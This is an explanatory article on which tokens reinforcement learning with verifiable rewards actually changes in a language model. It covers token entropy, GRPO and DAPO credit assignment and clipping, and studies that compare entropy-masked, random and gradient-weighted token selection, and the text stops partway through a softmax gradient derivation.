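# Where in a response reinforcement learning changes a language model

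## What does reinforcement learning adjust in a language model?

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, a grader scores the result, and an optimiser makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, use it late in training, after a model has learned to predict text by training on an enormous body of writing. They use it to improve the model's mathematics and programming and to shape its conduct, such as which requests it refuses. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, names OpenAI's o1 and the open-weight DeepSeek R1 as the first models to succeed with training that rewards correct answers. The rest of the industry adopted this training soon afterwards.

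The grade is usually a single number for the whole response, recording whether the problem was solved. A response is a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each at its own position. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) gives a range from about 500 tokens for a school-level word problem to more than 30,000 for hard competition mathematics, where DeepSeek R1 averages some 23,000. An agent that repairs software over dozens of turns can pass 100,000. Most of those tokens close a bracket, finish a word or copy a figure from the line above, and the grade carries almost no information about them. The popular training algorithms nonetheless give every token in the response the same credit or blame, which leaves open the question of which tokens the training actually changes.

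### Next-token distributions and entropy

A language model produces a response one token at a time. At each position, it uses the prompt and the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which often contains more than 100,000. These probabilities are the next-token distribution at that position. The software draws one token at random in proportion to the probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. In principle this draw is the only source of randomness, so two responses to the same prompt are identical up to the first position where the draws differ. After that, the model computes its probabilities from different text, so the rest of the two responses may differ as well.

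Training affects a response only indirectly. It changes the model's weights, which changes the probability distribution from which each token is sampled.

Some of these distributions are nearly settled and others are wide open. Token entropy puts a number on the difference. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, define it at position $t$ as

$$H_t = \sum_{v} p_t(v)\,\log \frac{1}{p_t(v)}$$

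where $p_t(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

If one token at a position has probability 0.97 and three others have 0.01 each, the likely token contributes about 0.03 nats to the entropy and each rare one about 0.046, for a total of roughly 0.17. If the probabilities are instead 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the four terms are 0.37, 0.36, 0.32 and 0.23, and the entropy is about 1.28 nats, not far below the 1.39 nats of four equally likely tokens. Raising *e* to the entropy gives a rough count of the plausible tokens at each position, which is 1.2 at the first and 3.6 at the second.

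Entropy is a property of the probability distribution at a given position in the text. A "high-entropy token" is a token written at a position where entropy was high, and the same word a few lines later may be at a position with almost none. Entropy also depends on the sampling temperature, which divides the model's raw scores before they are converted to probabilities. At temperature 0.5, the open distribution above becomes about 0.53, 0.30, 0.13 and 0.03, and its entropy drops to 1.08 nats, even though the model is unchanged.

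### One step of training

Most experiments on this question use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a term *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced. Earlier methods trained a second model to predict which responses people would prefer, and used its predictions as the reward. RLVR replaces that reward model with a verification function. In Lambert's example, a prompt asks for the sum of all primes below 20, and a short program extracts the final number from the response and compares it with 77. For code, the program runs unit tests. Neither check separately scores the reasoning that leads to the answer.

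A step begins with a batch of prompts. For each one the current model writes a group of responses. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the algorithm GRPO (group relative policy optimization), sampled 64 per question; *DAPO* (2025), which introduced a widely used successor, sampled 16. The checker marks each response, and the marks become advantages. An advantage is how much better a response scored than the others in its group, in standard deviations:

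$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward of response $i$ and $G$ is the size of the group.

Suppose the group has eight responses, two of them correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct response gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433, or −0.58. (*DAPO* scores a wrong answer as −1, but the rescaling gives the same two advantages.) A correct response gets a larger advantage when fewer of the others are correct. If only one of the eight were correct, it would get +2.65 and the other seven would get −0.38. If all eight were right, or all eight wrong, every advantage would be zero and the prompt would contribute nothing to the update.

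Every token then gets the same number as the response it belongs to. If a wrong response contains two thousand tokens of correct algebra and one sign error, all of them get −0.58. The tokens of a failed approach get +1.73 if the model abandoned it and went on to reach the correct answer.

GRPO is based on PPO (proximal policy optimization). PPO trains a second network, typically about as large as the language model, to estimate at each position how well the response is going, so it can give each token its own advantage. *DeepSeekMath* dropped this network to save memory and computation, and because it is hard to train a network to be accurate at every token when the reward arrives only at the last one.

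Although every token in a response gets the same credit, on average the scheme favors choices that lead to correct answers. When the model chooses among several tokens that make no difference to the result, each choice appears in both right and wrong responses, and over enough samples the upward and downward pushes cancel. If one choice leads to correct answers more often than the others, it receives more than its share of +1.73s. This rests on an identity that Lambert sets out, that subtracting from the reward any amount that does not depend on the token chosen leaves the expected update unchanged. Individual updates are still noisy. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, attributes the high variance of early methods to this uniform credit, and Zhang calls it a crude approximation that works for shorter responses. It may work less well at 100,000 tokens.

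### Clipping

With the advantages in hand, the optimiser adjusts the weights to increase the GRPO objective:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t} L_{i,t}\Big]$$

The token at position $t$ of response $i$ contributes

$$L_{i,t} = \min\big(\hat{A}_i\, r_{i,t},\ \hat{A}_i\,\mathrm{clip}(r_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big]$$

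with

$$r_{i,t} = \pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})\,\big/\,\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(o_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, the reinforcement learning term for the model that chooses tokens. The $i$-th response is $o_i$, its length is $|o_i|$, and $s_{i,t}$ is the prompt $q$ followed by the part of the response before position $t$. The ratio $r_{i,t}$ is a token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights used to sample it. Without clipping, maximising $r_{i,t}\hat{A}_i$ would raise the probability of tokens with positive advantage and lower that of tokens with negative advantage, without limit.

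The clip function keeps the ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon$ usually 0.2. Together with the minimum, it cancels a token's update only when the advantage is positive and the token's probability has already risen by more than 20% since sampling, or when the advantage is negative and the probability has already fallen by more than 20%. A token whose probability has moved in the wrong direction still gets its full update, however far the ratio is outside that range. Every ratio equals 1 at the first adjustment after sampling, so clipping can have an effect only when developers make several adjustments from the same batch. *DeepSeekMath* made one adjustment per batch, and *DAPO* made sixteen.

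The last term, weighted by $\beta$, penalizes the model for differing from a frozen reference copy, usually the model from before this training. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

DAPO keeps the group-relative advantage but changes much of the rest of the method. It removes the KL penalty, on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length will move far from its starting point anyway. It also raises the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28, because that limit mainly restricts unlikely tokens, and leaves the lower limit unchanged. At 0.2, a token with probability 0.01 gets no further upward push once it passes 0.012, while a token at 0.9 has a ceiling of 1.08, which no probability can reach. The comparison point resets with each new batch, so the difference compounds. If the ceiling were exact, raising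 a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.1 would take at least thirteen batches with a limit of 0.2 and at least ten with 0.28.

DAPO makes two further changes that affect how much each token counts. GRPO averages over the tokens of each response before averaging over responses, so a token in a 1,000-token response has ten times the weight of one in a 10,000-token response with the same advantage. DAPO weighs all tokens in the group equally. It also discards prompts whose responses are all right or all wrong and samples others to fill the batch. On the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-32B, *DAPO* reports scores on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, of 30% for plain GRPO and 50% for the full DAPO method. When the developers added the changes one by one, the higher clipping limit raised the score by two points and filtering prompts raised it by eight. Clipping was therefore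 not the main source of the gain on that test, but it directly affects which tokens the model can learn from.

Lambert points out that clipping can remove the training signal from rare but important tokens, such as those in a key reasoning step that the model seldom writes. Two later algorithms handle the signal differently. CISPO limits how strongly each token's signal counts but never sets it to zero, and GSPO computes a single probability ratio for the whole response instead of one per token.

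Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the main alternative, trains the model to imitate responses from another source by raising the probability of each token in them. Reinforcement learning trains the model on responses it wrote itself, and can either raise or lower the probability of their tokens.

Commercial models go through several rounds of both SFT and reinforcement learning. Lambert describes recent recipes that use the two methods to train separate specialist models and then merge them into one, as the Chinese model Kimi K3 did with nine specialists. The experiments on where in a response training changes the model each examine a single stage of reinforcement learning. In these experiments, "base model" means the model just before that stage, whatever training it had earlier, and "RL model" means the model just after it.

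### Four meanings of "where"

The question of where reinforcement learning acts in a response can have four meanings. These meanings can refer to different tokens, so an argument that switches between them can reach a wrong conclusion even if all its measurements are correct.

The question may be about where the model was uncertain, meaning the positions with high entropy. Entropy takes little compute to measure, since it needs only one model and one pass over the text. It is also intuitive, because a position with several plausible next tokens resembles a fork in the road. Wang and colleagues, who trained on only the most uncertain fifth of tokens, call them "forking tokens".

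A claim about where reinforcement learning changes a response may also refer to where the update is large. The size of the update depends on the advantage, clipping, response length and the token's own probability, because the same advantage moves an unlikely token more than a nearly certain one. Update size describes only one moment in training, however, and over hundreds of steps, large updates in opposite directions can leave a distribution roughly where it began.

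To find where the trained model differs from the base model, researchers feed the same text to both and measure the distance between their next-token distributions at every position. The distributions can differ at a position even if no token there received a large update, because all positions share the same weights and training in one context also changes predictions in others. The result also depends on who or what wrote the text. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), a study from Alibaba's Qwen group, uses responses written by the RL model, so it measures how the base model would have to change to follow them.

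Then there is the matter of where the outcome is decided. *OPPO* (2026) gives this a precise form. Let $V_t$ be the expected reward from position $t$ onward, if the model carries on writing as it normally would. The ideal credit for the token at $t$ is the change it makes:

$$A_t = V_{t+1} - V_t$$

Summed over a whole response, these changes come to $R - V_0$, the final reward minus the reward expected at the start. In the earlier group of eight, if the model's true success rate on the prompt is one in four, a correct response has 0.75 of credit to divide among its tokens. It might gain 0.05 while setting up the problem, 0.55 on choosing a good substitution and 0.15 over the remaining algebra, with most tokens getting nothing. GRPO would give every token in the response +1.73. The model does not output $V_t$, so one has to train a network to estimate it or cut the response at many points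 and generate continuations from each, which takes a lot of compute.

A position can score high on one of these measures and low on another. If the four tokens in the open distribution above are near-synonyms, such as "so", "thus", "hence" and "therefore", the entropy is still 1.28 nats, but the expected reward may be the same whichever one is sampled.

A settled distribution can also mislead by making a position look unimportant when training could change it greatly. Suppose the model gives probability 0.97 to a token that ruins the answer, and the remaining 0.03 to three alternatives that would each leave a 90% chance of success. Before the token is drawn, the expected reward is 0.03 × 0.9, or 0.027. In a typical response the model makes the mistake and the expected reward falls to zero, a change too small to notice. Entropy is also low, so the outcome appears to have been settled earlier.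 But training that moved most of the probability onto the alternatives would raise the success rate from about 3% towards 90%, and comparing the model before and after training would show a very large difference at this position.

Measurements show some of the same separation. *Sparse but Critical* finds that a DAPO-trained model departs from its base at some positions where the base was confident as well as some where it was unsure, and that some of the uncertain positions hardly change. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) identifies recurring phrases of three to five words that steer a solution, such as "let's try a different approach", and labels the tokens inside them as planning tokens. These tokens have consistently higher entropy than the rest, so on average uncertainty and steering go together. However, the label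 is based on how common a phrase is across solutions, not on whether it changed the answer, so the result links uncertainty to phrasing but doesn't show how many of the uncertain tokens affect the outcome.

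## Does training on only the most uncertain tokens work?

Wang and colleagues tested whether the most uncertain tokens carry the useful training signal by having the optimiser ignore all the others. On mathematics, models trained this way learned as well as models trained on every token, and the largest model learned better. Several follow-up studies added controls that the original lacked. On the whole, their results weaken the case that uncertainty is what makes the chosen tokens useful.

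### Where the uncertainty lies

Wang and colleagues first had Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters, answer questions from the 2024 and 2025 AIME at temperature 1, and computed the entropy at more than a million positions. At about half of these (50.64%) the entropy was below 0.01 nats, so the model was almost certain what to write. Only a fifth of positions had more than 0.672 nats. A 60:40 split between two tokens has 0.673 nats, so the least uncertain "forking tokens" are at positions where the model is choosing between roughly two candidates.

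They then computed the average entropy of each token that appeared more than 100 times. Connectives such as "wait", "however", "unless", "thus" and "because" had the highest averages, along with words that introduce an assumption or a definition, such as "suppose", "assume" and "define". Word endings, fragments of code and pieces of mathematical expressions had the lowest.

A second test, which involved no training, used separate sampling temperatures for positions with entropy above 0.672 nats and for all other positions. The researchers varied one temperature while holding the other at 1. Lowering the temperature at uncertain positions hurt AIME scores much more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it at uncertain positions did much better than raising it elsewhere, which could reduce the output to nonsense. Wang and colleagues take this as confirmation that the uncertain positions work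 as forks, where the response can go in different directions, and that keeping them uncertain helps.

Part of that asymmetry follows from arithmetic. Suppose a settled position has one token at 0.97 and three at 0.01. Halving the temperature cuts the chance of drawing a rare token from 3% to 0.03%, which hardly matters because the model already wrote the likely token nearly every time. Doubling the temperature raises the chance to 23%, and that error rate at every routine position would ruin any long calculation, whether or not the uncertain positions decided the answer. The harm from lowering the temperature at uncertain positions is more informative, because it means the model did worse when it picked its most likely tokens there more often.

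### Training on the top fifth

The training experiment adds one factor to DAPO:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{\sum_i |o_i|}\sum_{i}\sum_{t} \mathbb{1}[H_{i,t} \ge \tau]\; L_{i,t}\Big]$$

Here $L_{i,t}$ is the clipped term for each token, without the KL penalty, and $\tau$ is the entropy threshold that separates the top 20% of tokens in the batch from the rest. The indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 for tokens at or above $\tau$ and 0 otherwise. The model still writes whole responses and the checker grades them as before, but the indicator keeps the other 80% of tokens from contributing to the weight update.

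Wang and colleagues trained three Qwen3 base models this way on about 17,000 mathematics problems, with responses of up to 20,480 tokens. They tested each model on six mathematics benchmarks, with 16 responses per question.

| Base model | Tokens used | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | Average of six (%) | Mean length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | all | 55.8 | 45.6 | 66.6 | 5,849 |
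| Qwen3-32B | top 20% | 63.5 | 56.7 | 70.7 | 7,227 |
| Qwen3-14B | all | 45.2 | 38.1 | 61.4 | 4,752 |
| Qwen3-14B | top 20% | 50.4 | 42.9 | 64.4 | 7,628 |
| Qwen3-8B | all | 33.3 | 25.4 | 53.7 | 4,022 |
| Qwen3-8B | top 20% | 34.6 | 26.3 | 54.2 | 5,508 |

The gain on AIME 2025 is 11 points at 32 billion parameters, about 5 at 14 billion and under 1 at 8 billion. Wang and colleagues read this as a scaling trend and suggest that small models lack the capacity to use the extra exploration, but the trend is based on only three model sizes. Each AIME has 30 questions, so 11 points is a little over three questions. Sampling noise can shift a score based on 480 answers by about two points, which is more than either AIME gain at 8 billion. With further training and a longer limit of 29,696 tokens, the 32-billion model reached 68.1% on AIME 2024.

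The researchers also varied the fraction of tokens they trained on. On the 8-billion model, training on the top 10%, 20% or 50% by entropy gave similar scores. On the two larger models, the top 10% did slightly worse than the top 20%, and using every token did clearly worse. Training the 8-billion model on the 80% of tokens with the lowest entropy substantially reduced its scores. The top-20% runs also kept the model's average entropy higher during training than the other fractions did, and the researchers suggest that leaving out the other tokens helps by preserving exploration.

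### What a masked update tests

Wang and colleagues conclude from these runs that uncertain tokens drive nearly all the gains from RLVR. The experiment supports only the narrower claim that updates computed from a fifth of the tokens are enough to train the model. It doesn't show where in a response the model's behaviour changes. Because the weights are shared across positions, the update also shifts predictions at positions that the mask excluded. A model trained only on uncertain tokens could end up making quite different predictions at settled ones, and its benchmark scores would not reveal this.

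They also trained Qwen3-14B with ordinary DAPO and compared which positions in the trained model's responses fell in the top fifth by entropy under the base model and under the trained one. The two sets overlapped by 86.7% at the end of training, compared with 20% expected by chance. Entropy also changed most at positions where it was already high. So training largely preserved where the model was uncertain, but it may still have changed which tokens were most likely there. If a position goes from 60:40 in favour of "so" to 60:40 in favour of "but", its entropy stays at 0.673 nats and it counts as unchanged, although the most likely token is different.

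Some of the improvement in scores from training with the mask may come from longer responses, which leave more room to check a calculation or try again. Models trained with the mask wrote responses that were 24% longer at 32 billion parameters, 60% longer at 14 billion and 37% longer at 8 billion. Length can't explain all of the improvement, because the 14-billion model's responses grew most but the 32-billion model's scores improved most. Still, the experiment doesn't separate the effect of better choices at forks from that of a general push towards writing more.

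The more serious gaps are in the controls. Wang and colleagues report one score per configuration, with no spread across repeated training runs. They compare several fractions of the entropy ranking, but they do not compare the top fifth with a fifth chosen at random. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the result depends on selecting uncertain tokens or whether a random fifth would work about as well.

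### A fifth chosen at random

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran that control on Qwen3-8B-Base in *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*. In a first set of DAPO runs, on a reduced training set, the model scored 42.6% on held-out mathematics problems when trained on a random 20% of tokens and 43.6% when trained on all tokens.

The mathematics makes this less surprising than it sounds. The full update is an average of the gradients from all $T$ tokens, and the average over a random sample has the same expected value. If each token has probability $p$ of selection, the expected squared error is approximately

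$$\frac{1-p}{pT}\,\overline{V}$$

where $\overline{V}$ is the mean squared size of a single token's gradient. At $p = 0.2$ this is $4\overline{V}/T$, so with enough tokens a random fifth points in nearly the same direction as the whole. The formula doesn't apply to a fifth chosen by entropy, which can point somewhere else.

In a second set of runs, with more data and a limit of 8,192 tokens per response, Li and colleagues compared several ways of choosing which fifth of the tokens to train on. The average covers four mathematics benchmarks, and the ranges show the spread over repeated runs.

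| Tokens used for the update | AIME (%) | Average of four (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5.8 ± 0.9 | 34.4 ± 0.5 |
| Random 20% | 8.1 ± 1.0 | 33.7 ± 0.7 |
| Most uncertain 20% | 1.8 ± 1.3 | 34.4 ± 1.1 |
| 20% with the most focused attention | 5.6 ± 0.8 | 31.7 ± 0.4 |
| 20% with the most diffuse attention | 4.6 ± 6.0 | 22.1 ± 10.6 |

On average, training on a random fifth of the tokens and training on the most uncertain fifth both come within a point of full training, and results vary too much between runs to rank the two. A model of this size can therefore learn from a fifth of its tokens even when they aren't chosen by entropy. This is the most direct evidence against attributing the original result to uncertainty.

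The results on individual benchmarks are harder to reconcile with the original. On MATH, a set of mostly easier competition problems, training on the most uncertain fifth of tokens scored higher than training on all of them (74.4% against 71.8%). It scored much lower on AIME, where Wang and colleagues saw their largest gains. All the AIME scores here are low, perhaps partly because of the shorter response limit and strict answer format. Uncertainty does identify tokens that training can't rely on alone, even if the most uncertain tokens have no clear advantage over a random mix. Training on the *least* uncertain fifth taught the model almost nothing, and its responses shrank to nearly zero length.

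In *Not All Tokens Are Needed*, Sang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested random token selection as a way to save computation. Their method keeps each token with a set probability and divides each kept token's contribution by that probability, so the expected update equals the full one. If the probability is one half, each kept token counts double. This makes the update noisier, because the expected squared size of a token's contribution rises by the same factor, twofold at one half and fivefold at one fifth.

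Sang and colleagues ran GRPO five times per method on each of two models. On Qwen3-8B, training on a random half of the tokens closely matched full training. Both scored 76.8% on the MATH500 benchmark, and the random half scored 24.5% against 25.7% on AIME 2024 and 20.7% against 20.2% on AIME 2025. On the older Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the MATH500 scores were again equal, at 61.0%, but the AIME 2024 score fell from 25.9% with full training to 19.0% with the random half. Sang and colleagues count that as parity because the 95% confidence intervals overlap, but they barely do, and the interval for the random half is 6.6 points either way, so a real loss is quite possible.

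The results depend on which half of the tokens is used for training. Always keeping the first half of each response lowered Qwen3-8B's scores to 63.3% on MATH500 and 19.0% on AIME 2024. Cutting each response at a random point instead, and giving extra weight to the later tokens because they survive less often, brought the scores back to 76.4% and 23.6%, with 29% less time spent on the update. Similarly, Li and colleagues found that training on only the first fifth of each response barely taught the model, while training on only the last fifth worked better but stayed well below full training.

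These random controls cover only models of up to 8 billion parameters, where Wang and colleagues also found almost no gain. At 14 and 32 billion, their mask beat full training by several points. On this account, a random fifth of the tokens approximates full training, so it should not beat full training by 11 points. If the 32-billion result holds up over repeated runs, random selection is unlikely to explain it.

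### Attention as an alternative to uncertainty

The last two rows of the table above come from a different property of tokens. When a model computes a token, it draws on earlier positions through a mechanism called attention, which gives each of them a weight, with the weights summing to one. Li and colleagues compute the entropy of these weights:

$$H_t^{\text{attn}} = -\frac{1}{\log N_t}\sum_{j=1}^{N_t} a_{t,j}\log a_{t,j}$$

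Here $a_{t,j}$ is the attention weight on position $j$, averaged over the heads in one middle layer, and $N_t$ is the number of positions the model can attend to. A value near 0 means the token draws on a few positions, and a value near 1 means it draws on many.

The number of positions a token draws on is only weakly related to its entropy, with a correlation of −0.19 across 97,995 tokens. "Wait" and "maybe" tend to be uncertain but draw on few positions, while words such as "divide" and "minus" can be easy to predict and still draw on many.

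Training on the fifth of tokens with the most focused attention was stable but levelled off early. Training on the fifth with the most diffuse attention collapsed in five of eight runs, with the first signs at around step 22. In some of these runs the responses shrank, in others their length became erratic and the reward fell, and in others accuracy rose and then declined. The three runs that didn't collapse averaged 12.3% on AIME, compared with 5.8% for training on all tokens. Li and colleagues treat this as a hint that the tokens contain useful signal, not as evidence that the method works. They are right to do so, because counting only the successful runs would make almost any unstable method look better.

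The way the loss was averaged might have caused some of the instability. Dividing by the number of selected tokens gave each one about five times the weight it would have had if the loss were divided by the length of the whole response. Training on the diffuse fifth still failed when the loss was divided by the whole length, but through weak learning and short responses instead of sudden spikes in the gradient. The weighting affects how the runs fail, but doesn't explain why training on the diffuse group fails and training on the focused group doesn't.

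The best scores in the study came from keeping every token. Li and colleagues weighted tokens by attention entropy and shifted the emphasis during training from focused tokens to diffuse ones. Over three seeds, this raised the average from 34.4% to 37.2%, and computing attention entropy from a shallower or deeper layer gave similar results. Reversing the order barely changed the average (36.9%), but the original order did much better on AIME (9.8% against 3.8%). These results weaken the case for uncertainty as the criterion in a different way from the random control, because attention entropy has little relation to uncertainty but also separates useful updates from harmful ones. It seems to work better for weighting tokens than for excluding them.

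### Better rules than entropy

Token entropy has known flaws as a measure of how much a choice matters. *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that the closeness of the top two candidates is what matters, whereas entropy measures the spread of the whole distribution. Suppose one token has probability 0.9 and 10,000 others share the remaining 0.1 equally. The entropy is 1.25 nats, almost as high as when four tokens have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, even though one token is the clear favourite. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) reports that near-synonyms, such as "company" and "company's", are a common problem for entropy in practice, so its method substitutes tokens and generates continuations to see whether the result changes. *Beyond Entropy* (2026) argues more generally that high entropy reflects uncertainty and not a useful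 direction to explore.

A different weakness appears when the mask compares tokens from different responses. Lv, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *GMTS*, start from the size of each token's gradient. For a sampled token with probability $p$, the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the model's raw scores has length

$$G = \sqrt{(1-p)^2 + \sum_{j} p_j^2}$$

where the sum runs over all the other tokens. At $p = 0.999$ this is at most 0.0014, and at $p = 0.5$ it lies between 0.5 and 0.71. Within a response, then, high entropy and large gradients go together, and the mask discards far less of the learning signal than "80% of tokens" suggests. About half of the tokens in the original survey had entropy below 0.01 nats and would have contributed next to nothing anyway.

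The relationship does not hold across responses, because the update also depends on the advantage. Lv and colleagues therefore use gradient-magnitude token selection (GMTS), which ranks tokens by entropy multiplied by the absolute size of the coefficient on their gradient. Under DAPO, that coefficient is the advantage times the probability ratio, or zero if clipping has cancelled the update. In the earlier group of eight responses, two of which were correct, a token at 0.5 nats in a correct response scores 0.5 × 1.73, or 0.87, and a token at 1.2 nats in a wrong response scores 1.2 × 0.58, or 0.70. GMTS therefore ranks the first token higher, although an entropy mask would select the second one first.

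They compared the two rules with full training, using mathematics, programming and commonsense questions and Qwen2.5 models of two sizes. Each rule kept 20% of tokens. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Task and model size | DAPO, all | DAPO, entropy | DAPO, GMTS | GRPO, all | GRPO, entropy | GRPO, GMTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 1.5B | 41.1 | 40.0 | 41.6 | 38.8 | 39.6 | 40.9 |
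| Mathematics, 7B | 48.5 | 48.8 | 50.1 | 49.5 | 46.4 | 49.8 |
| Programming, 1.5B | 45.7 | 44.7 | 46.6 | 45.6 | 44.7 | 46.6 |
| Programming, 7B | 55.2 | 54.8 | 55.5 | 54.3 | 54.4 | 55.1 |
| Commonsense, 1.5B | 65.0 | 65.5 | 66.3 | 64.3 | 65.4 | 66.0 |
| Commonsense, 7B | 75.6 | 74.8 | 76.3 | 73.2 | 74.0 | 75.3 |

The entropy mask beats full training in six of the twelve comparisons and loses in the other six, scoring 0.3 points lower on average. GMTS beats full training in all twelve, by an average of 1.1 points. Each figure comes from a single seed, so any one gap is weak evidence, but twelve wins out of twelve are harder to attribute to chance. Lv and colleagues also report that GMTS beats the entropy mask by 1.9 points on Qwen3-8B. That comparison is weaker because they took the other scores from the original study, which allowed responses five times as long.

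In one of their side experiments, training the 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model on only the least uncertain 80% of tokens raised its score from 13.0% to 35.8%, while training on all tokens raised it to 41.1%. The model got about four fifths of the gain without the most uncertain tokens, which is hard to reconcile with the original claim that those tokens account for nearly all of it. However, some of the early improvement may come from learning the answer format, which the model could learn from routine tokens. Another experiment varied the fraction of tokens kept by entropy under DAPO. Scores were 37.9% when keeping the top 10%, 40.0% at 20% and 41.0% at 50%, so 20% was not the best value here.

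Lv, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Tokens Matter?*, look at the token the model actually drew as well as the distribution it came from. Their relative surprisal index (RSI) is

$$\mathrm{RSI}_t = 1 + \frac{\log \pi(o_t)}{H_t}$$

where $\pi(o_t)$ is the probability of the sampled token. The index is zero for a token exactly as surprising as the distribution's average, positive for a more predictable one and negative for a less predictable one. In the open distribution of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the likeliest token scores 0.28 and the least likely −0.80. At the settled position, the 0.97 token scores 0.82 and each 0.01 token about −26.

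The method trains only on tokens with scores between −6 and an upper limit of 0.8 to 0.95, depending on the model. This excludes the most predictable tokens and unlikely tokens sampled where the model was confident. The limits are meant to reconcile training on uncertain positions with the opposite advice that low-probability tokens should not dominate the update.

Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 base models with GRPO and a limit of 4,096 tokens, and averaged accuracy over six AIME and AMC contests. At 1.5 billion parameters, full training scored 12.2%, the entropy mask 11.6% and RSI 14.3%. At 3 billion, the scores were 18.5%, 17.9% and 21.8%, and at 7 billion they were 29.1%, 29.9% and 31.2%. The entropy mask scored slightly below full training at the two smaller sizes and slightly above it at the largest, which matches the direction of the original scaling trend but not its strength.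 The mask also made responses a little shorter than full training did, so the lengthening in the original experiment isn't an automatic effect of the mask.

The RSI gains are probably smaller than reported. Each run used one seed, and the headline result at each size uses whichever of three upper limits scored best on the same test questions. With the other two limits, the gains shrink to between 0.1 and 1.1 points. However, they remain positive in all nine combinations of size and limit, and a simpler filter that kept only tokens with probability between 0.1 and 0.9 did worse than full training at every size. Compared with entropy, RSI also picks out more of the positions where training most changes the model's distribution.

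Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CreditFilter*, keep entropy but change how to use it. Because the original mask sets one threshold for a whole batch, a long, uncertain and wrong response can keep most of its tokens while a confident, correct one loses all of them. Their method ranks tokens within each response and reduces the weight gradually:

$$w(q) = \max\big(2^{-q/\lambda},\ \varepsilon\big)$$

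Here $q$ is the token's rank as a fraction of the response, from 0 for the most uncertain to 1 for the least. In correct responses $\lambda$ is 0.10, so the weight halves with every further 10% of tokens until it reaches a floor of 0.1. In wrong responses $\lambda$ is 0.14 and there is no floor. Both values of $\lambda$ come from measuring, in the base model, how quickly two independent draws of the next token become less likely to differ as $q$ increases.

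On Qwen3-8B-Base, this method beat DAPO by an average of 7.7 points on MATH500, 10.5 on AIME 2024 and 9.1 on AIME 2025 over three seeds. The method also changes other parts of the update, for example by giving less weight to correct responses to easy prompts, which accounts for some of the gain. It trained on 2.1 times as many tokens as DAPO in the same number of steps, but it still led when Zhao and colleagues compared the two at equal token counts.

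They also reran the original entropy mask from its released script. On one seed, it scored four to five points below their method on the three benchmarks, which implies that it also beat full training by a few points. This is the best independent support for the entropy mask at 8 billion parameters, but it conflicts with the finding of Li and colleagues, who saw no average gain on the same base model. The two studies used different training data, response limits and scoring rules, and any of these differences could matter more than the choice of tokens.

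### Outside Qwen and outside mathematics

The evidence outside mathematics is mixed. Wang and colleagues found that their 32-billion-parameter model, trained only on mathematics, did better on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench with the mask than without it. That result measures transfer from mathematics, and results from training directly on other domains are less favourable. In the GMTS experiments, the entropy mask did worse than full training in three of four programming comparisons and better in three of four on commonsense questions, mostly by a point or less. *EARL* (2025) applies an entropy mask to reinforcement learning for writing hardware designs in code. It sets a separate threshold for each response so that differences between prompts don't affect which tokens are selected.

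There is much less evidence from models outside the Qwen family. The controlled comparisons in the later studies all use Qwen models, so they can't rule out that the effect depends on how Alibaba prepared those models. Wang and colleagues also tested Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The base model solved only about 1% of the training problems and kept repeating words, so they first fine-tuned it on 10,000 correct solutions written by Qwen3-32B, then ran reinforcement learning on the remaining 7,398 problems. The mask again beat full training and produced longer responses, but both versions scored so low on AIME that the researchers call the result less convincing. The result also isn't fully independent of Qwen, because the Llama model had just learned to imitate Qwen's solutions and may have picked up Qwen's pattern of certain and uncertain tokens.

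## Why does the same reward move some tokens more than others?

GRPO and DAPO give every token in a response the same advantage, yet one token's update can be about a hundred times the size of another's. Most of the difference comes from the step that turns the model's raw scores into probabilities. Clipping then removes some of the largest updates, and the number depends on how often the optimiser reuses each batch.

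### From probability to update size

For each token $v$ in its vocabulary, the model computes a raw score $z_v$, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Suppose the model samples token $o$, which has probability $p$. Its log-probability is $z_o$ minus the logarithm of the sum in the denominator. Differentiating gives $1-p$ for the token's own logit and $-p_v$ for the logit of every other token. The objective multiplies both by $w$, the advantage times the probability ratio:

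$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_v} = \begin{cases} w\,(1-p) & \text{if } v = o \\ -w\,p_v & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

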